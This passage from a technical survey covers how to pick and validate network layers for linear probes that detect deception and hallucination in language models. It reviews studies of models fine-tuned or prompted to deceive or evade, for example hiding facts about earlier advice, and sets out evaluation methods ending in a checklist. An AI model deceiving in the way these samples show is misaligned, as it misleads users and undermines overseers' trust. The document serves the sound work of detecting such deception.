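Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is largely separate from the mark fine-tuning left in the control, because the two directions are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.05. But two rounds of fine-tuning might leave unrelated marks, so the direction that separates the honest version from the dishonest one could also be a mark of fine-tuning and still be at right angles to the one in the control. Testing more pairs of models, each trained on different correct and incorrect answers, would show whether they share a common direction.

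The probe also failed when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. Its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models, so the direction depended heavily on the original wording. Zolfaghari calls the behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that the models knew the right answers or meant to hide them. The experiment is useful mainly as a warning that a probe can be perfect and the geometry can change strikingly without any evidence of deceptive intent.

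### Semantic surface area

Some researchers have tried to detect deception from geometry without training a probe. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, argues that deception takes more internal work than a direct answer and should leave a more complicated path through the network. The proposed measure, semantic surface area, adds up the length and bending of that path:

$$A' = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S_i + \gamma\,\kappa_i\right)$$

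Here $S_i$ is how far the activation moves in step $i$, with more weight given to movement that changes the model's scores for the next token. $\kappa_i$ is how sharply the path turns, and $\gamma$ sets how much turning counts. Manson measured the activation after the attention part and again after the feed-forward part of every layer.

The result is one total for a whole response, so a researcher can't use it to choose which layer to probe. They could plot the terms layer by layer, but Manson does not test whether the terms peak at layers where probes work well.

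Manson gave two small models conversations in which the assistant had a reason to hide something about its earlier advice. Three other language models then labelled each response as explanatory, evasive or manipulative, and rated how transparent it was. For Llama-3.2-3B with deceptive prompts, the average surface area was 1,276 for the 40 responses rated low in transparency, 2,971 for the five rated medium and 2,396 for the two rated high. In both models, explanatory responses had a larger surface area than evasive ones.

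The less open responses had the simpler paths, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Length could be responsible. Manson notes that the number of steps depends on the number of tokens, and an explanation usually takes more words than an evasion. Dividing by the number of tokens, or comparing answers of equal length, would easily test this.

The results for the other model, Gemma-3-1B, are weaker. With deceptive prompts, all 61 responses on which the judges agreed had the same labels, so there were no groups to compare. With honest prompts, 60 of 63 were also rated evasive, so the reported difference ($p = 0.048$) depends on comparing them with only three others. The labels describe how open a response sounds, not whether the model intended to mislead, so even a reliable difference in surface area might reflect only style.

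Another geometric difference may be specific to one model. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) blended the last-layer activations of pairs of reasoning traces. In Olmo 3 7B, all 294 blends of honest traces still favoured the honest answer, but only 146 of 294 blends of deceptive traces still favoured the deceptive one. Honest traces in that model were also more alike than deceptive ones, with average similarities of 0.96 and 0.87, but in Gemma 3 4B the averages were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.94. The experiment used only the last layer, so it doesn't show whether the difference appears in other layers.

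### What the hallucination results suggest

Nobody appears to have published a test of a layer-selection rule based on intrinsic dimension (ID) for deception probes. The closest evidence comes from FEPoID, the rule that Wang and colleagues used to place hallucination probes at the first substantial peak of the ID curve. It usually selected a middle layer, and Boxo and colleagues found that deception was also easiest to detect in the middle layers. FEPoID would therefore probably avoid the worst layers for a deception probe, but so would choosing the middle layer without it.

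The hallucination results may not carry over further than that, because Wang and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question, whereas a deception monitor has to recognise lies unlike those in its training data. The layer where a probe scores best on familiar lies may not be the layer where its learned direction still works on new ones, and an ID curve gives no information about either.

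A researcher who wanted to try FEPoID would also have to decide which texts to use. The instruction pairs of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would be a poor choice, because every statement appears twice, which could lower the estimate just as the paired answers in TruthfulQA might. If a statement's twin at an early layer is typically a quarter as far away as the next neighbour, the median formula for TwoNN gives

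$$\hat d = \frac{\log 2}{\log 4} = 0.5$$

whatever the dimension of the rest of the cloud. As the instruction takes effect in later layers, the twins would move apart and the estimate would rise. The first peak might then mark the layer where the instruction had changed the activations most, which is the very signal that misled several of the probes tested by von Klinski and colleagues. Using only the honest half of each pair would remove the twins.

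The choice of token raises a similar problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score every token of a response and average the scores, while FEPoID uses one token from each answer. The two methods therefore use different clouds of activations, which may peak at different layers.

The existing measurements also don't show whether FEPoID would select a layer near 22 in Llama-3.3-70B. The closest comparison is the older Llama-2-70B, which also has 80 layers. In the film-review experiment by Valeriani and colleagues, its first valley came at 30% depth, or about layer 24, so its first peak must have come earlier. That is close enough to layer 22 to make FEPoID worth trying, but the experiment used a different model and different texts, which were not deceptive.

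## How to test a layer choice before relying on it

Suppose a researcher runs FEPoID on Llama-3.3-70B, it selects layer 24 of 80, and a probe trained on that layer detects deception with an AUROC of 0.93. That score alone isn't evidence for FEPoID, because layer 40 might have scored 0.94 and most other layers 0.92.

### Fixing the rule and choosing its competitors

A geometric rule has several adjustable parts: the estimator, the neighbourhood scale, the texts, the token and, for FEPoID, the look-ahead distance. A researcher who adjusts any of them after seeing probe scores has in effect used labels, as Yin and colleagues did when they added one layer to their rule. It is safer to write down every setting before scoring any probe on the test set. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) similarly registered their criteria for success in advance when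 they probed 16 models for the spelling of words.

The rule then needs competitors:

- A fixed middle layer, which requires no data.
- A random middle layer. The researcher trains a probe at every layer between, say, 40% and 70% depth and averages the AUROCs. A rule that can't beat this average has only rediscovered that middle layers tend to work.
- A small labelled sweep, with a few hundred labelled examples and a linear probe at each layer. Even five depths may be enough to avoid a bad choice. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) compares the first layer, the last and the three quarter points. The best depth varied with the model and task, but the intermediate ones were consistently among the best.
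- A probe that combines several layers, which may make the choice unnecessary.

### AUROC lost, not distance in layers

It is tempting to score a rule by how many layers separate its choice from the best one. A better measure is the AUROC it gives up:

$$\text{loss} = \text{AUROC}(\text{best layer}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{chosen layer})$$

The two can disagree badly. In this invented example, a rule selects layer 12 for both question sets:

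| Layer | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.861 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.910 | 0.909 |
| Set B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On set A, the rule picks a layer eight away from the best one and loses 0.005. On set B, it picks a layer only two away but loses 0.12. The distance on set A is also unstable, because a slightly different sample could move the best layer from 20 to 14.

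Lee, Seo and Lim report enough scores to calculate the loss for several simple choices. The figures below are averages over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. HaluEval and FaithDial are sets of conversations in which some replies contain unsupported claims. A negative loss means the method beat the best single layer.

| Choice | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
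| One quarter of the way | 0.085 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Middle | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Last | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Average of probes at all layers | 0.024 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| Average of the five best layers | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.003 |

On HaluEval, even a random layer loses only 0.018, so almost any rule would look good. TruthfulQA is a harder test, but the middle layer still loses only 0.016. A study that reports a small loss without also reporting the middle layer's loss therefore gives little evidence that its rule works.

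Small differences between two layers also need a significance test. Both layers are scored on the same test examples, so a researcher can resample those examples many times and recompute the difference each time. When Lee, Seo and Lim did this, the best layer's lead over the middle one was statistically significant in six of nine combinations of model and dataset.

### The optimism of choosing and scoring on the same data

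The score of the "best layer" in these comparisons is inflated if the researcher picks that layer using the test labels. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.84. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations and therefore similar errors, but it doesn't disappear.

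Nested cross-validation removes it by separating the data used to choose from the data used to score:

1. Split the examples into five parts, keeping all the answers to one question together.
2. Set one part aside. Split the other four again, and use only those to train probes at every layer and choose the best.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all four parts and score it on the fifth.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the test set, then average the five scores.

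The chosen layer may differ between rounds. The result estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including its choice of layer.

Choosing the layer on the test data often inflates scores only slightly. Acharya and colleagues compared 12 layers per model and found that it raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. When Lee, Seo and Lim repeated their analysis with nested cross-validation, the AUROCs changed by at most 0.010, but that is about as large as the average gap between the middle layer and the best one.

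Cho and colleagues ran this kind of check on two models. For Qwen2-7B, nested cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.910 for ordinary cross-validation. For GPT-2-Large, the nested score was 0.788, compared with 0.761. The nested score can be higher because the ordinary version always used eight directions, while the nested version could use a number that worked better. In their main experiment, GPT-2-Large did best with three directions.

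They conclude that their choices did not inflate the results, but their check supports the choice of the number of directions much better than the choice of layer. The main text describes using the inner loop to choose both, but the detailed protocol lists only the number of directions. Their inner split also didn't keep answers to the same question together, which could favour settings that memorise questions.

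### Control tasks and simpler explanations

A control task replaces the real labels with meaningless ones to test whether a probe can score well on its own. In John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 version, every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising which one belongs to each word. The gap between the probe's scores on the real and random tasks shows how much of its success memorisation can't explain.

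A simpler version shuffles the labels among the examples. Lee, Seo and Lim obtained an AUROC of 0.500 this way, so their procedure wasn't leaking test labels. It is worth shuffling before the layer search and running the entire search again, because this measures the optimism directly. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give the standard deviation of an AUROC when there is no signal at all:

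$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 100 of each, $\sigma_0$ is 0.041, and the best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.58 even if no layer carried any signal. A peak of 0.58 from a layer sweep on a test set this small may therefore be noise.

The formula also helps interpret failed tests. With 50 examples of each kind, $\sigma_0$ is 0.058, so a score of 0.55 is compatible with both no signal and a weak one. Hai and Li recommend calling such a test "underpowered" instead of concluding that the information is absent.

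Control tasks can't detect when a probe has learned something real but irrelevant, such as answer length. Detecting that requires a second classifier trained only on the suspected shortcut. Acharya and colleagues trained classifiers on a word's length and its set of letters, then counted only how much better the activation probes did. Probes had seemed to recover a word's last letter at the end of a sentence that merely mentioned the word, but their advantage over this stricter baseline was −0.01.

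### What each method costs

The saved activations take up 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 examples, 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates at two bytes each. Once they are on disk, a sweep of linear probes takes so little time that the seconds Wang and colleagues saved with FEPoID hardly matter.

Geometry is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, but training a probe on a large model may take few labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on true and false statements with between 32 and a million labels. They estimated how many labels a single-layer probe needs to get halfway from chance to its best score. For Qwen2.5 models, the number fell from 1,788 at half a billion parameters to 99 at 7 billion and 15 at 72 billion. A probe with that score is not good enough to be a finished detector, but it may be good enough to rule out poor layers.

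Simple probes also help when labels are few. Cho and colleagues reduced Qwen2-7B's activations to eight directions, then classified each answer by its distance from the average correct and average incorrect answer. The AUROC was 0.78 with 25 labels, 0.87 with 100 and 0.91 with 400.

The other reason to use geometry is that a researcher may not trust the labels. If the prompts reveal which answers are lies, a labelled sweep will favour layers where the prompt is easy to read. That may be why von Klinski and colleagues, who chose layers by accuracy on held-out training data, placed two published probes near the start of the network. An ID curve avoids this particular mistake because it is computed without labels, but it doesn't fix the final probe, which is still trained on them.

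### Probes that read several layers

LayerMix, the average of five probes that worked well for Lee, Seo and Lim, gave nearly the same result when it averaged three or seven layers (0.952 and 0.953). Averaging all the layers gave 0.944, because the weaker layers dilute the better ones.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a more elaborate design, CLAP, which treats the activations from successive layers as a sequence and trains a small transformer to weight them. Lee, Seo and Lim trained CLAP on the same activations and got an average AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.941 for a plain probe at the middle layer. However, they used ready-made answers from datasets, and CLAP was designed for text that the model generates.

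More complex probes can do better when there is more data. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one layer at the last token with a probe that reads every layer at every token. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352. On true and false statements in Qwen2.5-32B, the larger probe overtook the single-layer probe at about 9,100 labels. The larger probe also reads more tokens, so its advantage may not come entirely from the extra layers.

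Hollinsworth and colleagues read six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% depth in every model. For their simplest probes, they train one at each of these layers and average those whose training loss falls below a fixed limit. They make these choices without evaluation data. This method is a strong competitor to any geometric rule because it covers most places where the best layer could be. But like any multi-layer probe, it can't replace choosing a layer when the researcher wants to know the location.

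### Whether the choice holds on new data

A probe that fails when applied unchanged to a new dataset may need a new layer or, like many of the deception probes, only a new direction. The researcher can find out which by training a new probe at the same layer on labels from the new dataset. If the new probe does well, only the direction had to change.

Cho and colleagues' results for Qwen2-7B follow this pattern. A probe trained on TruthfulQA averaged 0.66 on three other datasets. When they kept layer 20 but fitted a new detector to each dataset, the AUROCs were 0.967, 0.963 and 0.914. They didn't sweep the layers again, so another layer might have done even better.

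Lee, Seo and Lim swept the layers on each dataset. The best layers were 14, 12 and 13 in Llama, 16, 14 and 14 in Mistral, and 18 every time in Qwen. But the directions separating correct from incorrect answers were nearly at right angles between datasets, with an average cosine of about 0.12. So for ready-made answers, the best layer transfers between datasets much better than the probe does. The same may not be true of answers the models write themselves, since Wang and colleagues found that the best layer for those varied substantially between question sets.

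Changing the token can move the useful layers much further. Acharya and colleagues trained probes to identify the letters in a word, both at the word itself and at the end of a prompt asking about it. At the word, about 70% of the signal above their baseline was present before the first layer. At the end of the prompt, the signal had a small bump at around 10% depth and rose again in the second half of the network, much more strongly in larger models. A layer chosen at one token therefore has to pass a new test before it is used at another.

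The same goes for prompt style. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on plain answers and tested it on unseen questions whose answers sometimes began with phrases such as "To be precise". The probe scored 0.926 at layer 20. These changes are mild, so a deception monitor would also need tests with role-play, long conversations and different instructions.

AUROC can hide another failure because it doesn't depend on the cut-off at which a monitor raises an alarm. In experiments by Moustafa and colleagues, the linear probe at 20% depth caught 96% of the harmful-choice lies at its default cut-off. Its AUROC on these was only 0.64, so it must also have flagged at least about a third of the honest answers. On knowledge denials, it caught 1% of lies at the same cut-off. A layer test should therefore include the detection and false-alarm rates at a cut-off fixed beforehand.

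### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers intervene on a readable direction to find out whether it affects the model's answers. Cho and colleagues did this in three ways, all at layers they had already chosen using labels.

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w$$

For Qwen2-7B, the direction was learned from 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other 617. Pushing towards "incorrect" raised the error rate from 0.56 to 0.61, and pushing towards "correct" lowered it to 0.52, a total difference of 9.1 percentage points. Random directions changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the learned one changed it by 0.3, so the effect wasn't just from disturbing the model. Across six models, the change from the learned direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

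This is good evidence that the direction influences what the model writes, but weaker evidence about truth, because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. In a separate test, Cho and colleagues found that this kind of scoring agreed poorly with a language-model judge. The experiment also used only one layer per model, so it can't show that the chosen layer was better than its neighbours.

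A steering test can fail because of the direction used rather than the layer. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, Lee, Seo and Lim changed multiple-choice accuracy by 5.8 points by steering along the difference between the average correct and average incorrect activations. Steering along the probe's weights at the same layer had only a weak, irregular effect, even though those weights are better for detection.

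Concept erasure removes information instead of adding it. In the simplest case, it deletes the part of each activation that lies along a unit direction $\hat w$:

$$h' = h - (\hat w\cdot h)\,\hat w$$

Cho and colleagues used a method called RLACE, which searches for the direction whose removal most harms a linear classifier's performance. Removing that direction in five models lowered AUROC from 0.77–0.94 to 0.48–0.51, which is chance. But they measured the classifier, not the model's answers, so the result shows only that the direction is necessary for linear detection. They also point out that for a yes-or-no label, removing one direction is enough in theory to prevent linear detection. Erasure should therefore succeed at poor layers too, so researchers can't use it to choose a layer.

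Distributed alignment search asks how many dimensions an effect needs. It learns $k$ perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and swaps the part of the activation along them between a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $b$:

$$h_a' = h_a - RR^\top h_a + RR^\top h_b$$

If those directions carry the signal, the prediction for $a$ should flip to "incorrect". Cho and colleagues tried $k$ from 1 to 32 in five models and got the best results with one to five dimensions. They conclude that at most five causal dimensions carry the effect. But the scores change little with $k$. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.943 with one dimension, 0.944 with three and 0.935 with 32, so the exact peak means little.

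Cho and colleagues' search is "causal" only with respect to a classifier's prediction. They ran it on saved activations, and the swaps had to flip that prediction. The language model never continued from the altered activations, so the search bounds the number of dimensions the classifier needs but doesn't show how many the model uses when it writes.

None of these experiments validates a layer chosen by geometry. To do that, a researcher would have to compare steering at that layer with steering at the middle layer, the best probe layer and a layer where probes do badly, using pushes of the same size relative to the activations. If steering worked equally well at all four layers, that result would confirm that the direction matters but give no reason to prefer the layer chosen by geometry.

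### Checklist

1. Write down the label, the token, the texts and every setting of the rule before looking at test scores.
2. Keep related examples together when splitting the data, including both answers to a question and both halves of an instruction pair.
3. Run the rule, then score the middle layer, the average middle layer, a small labelled sweep and a multi-layer probe on the same test set.
4. Report the AUROC lost against the best layer, with an interval, and report the middle layer's loss beside it.
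5. Use nested cross-validation for any method that chooses a layer with labels.
6. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search. Train a separate classifier on length, wording and other likely shortcuts.
7. Check that the test set is large enough to detect the difference that matters.
8. On each new dataset, prompt style and token, test the old probe unchanged, then train a new one at the same layer and sweep the other layers if labels allow.
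9. Fix the alarm cut-off in advance and report how many lies it catches and how many honest answers it flags.
10. Before claiming that the model uses the information, intervene while it writes, with random directions and other layers as controls.
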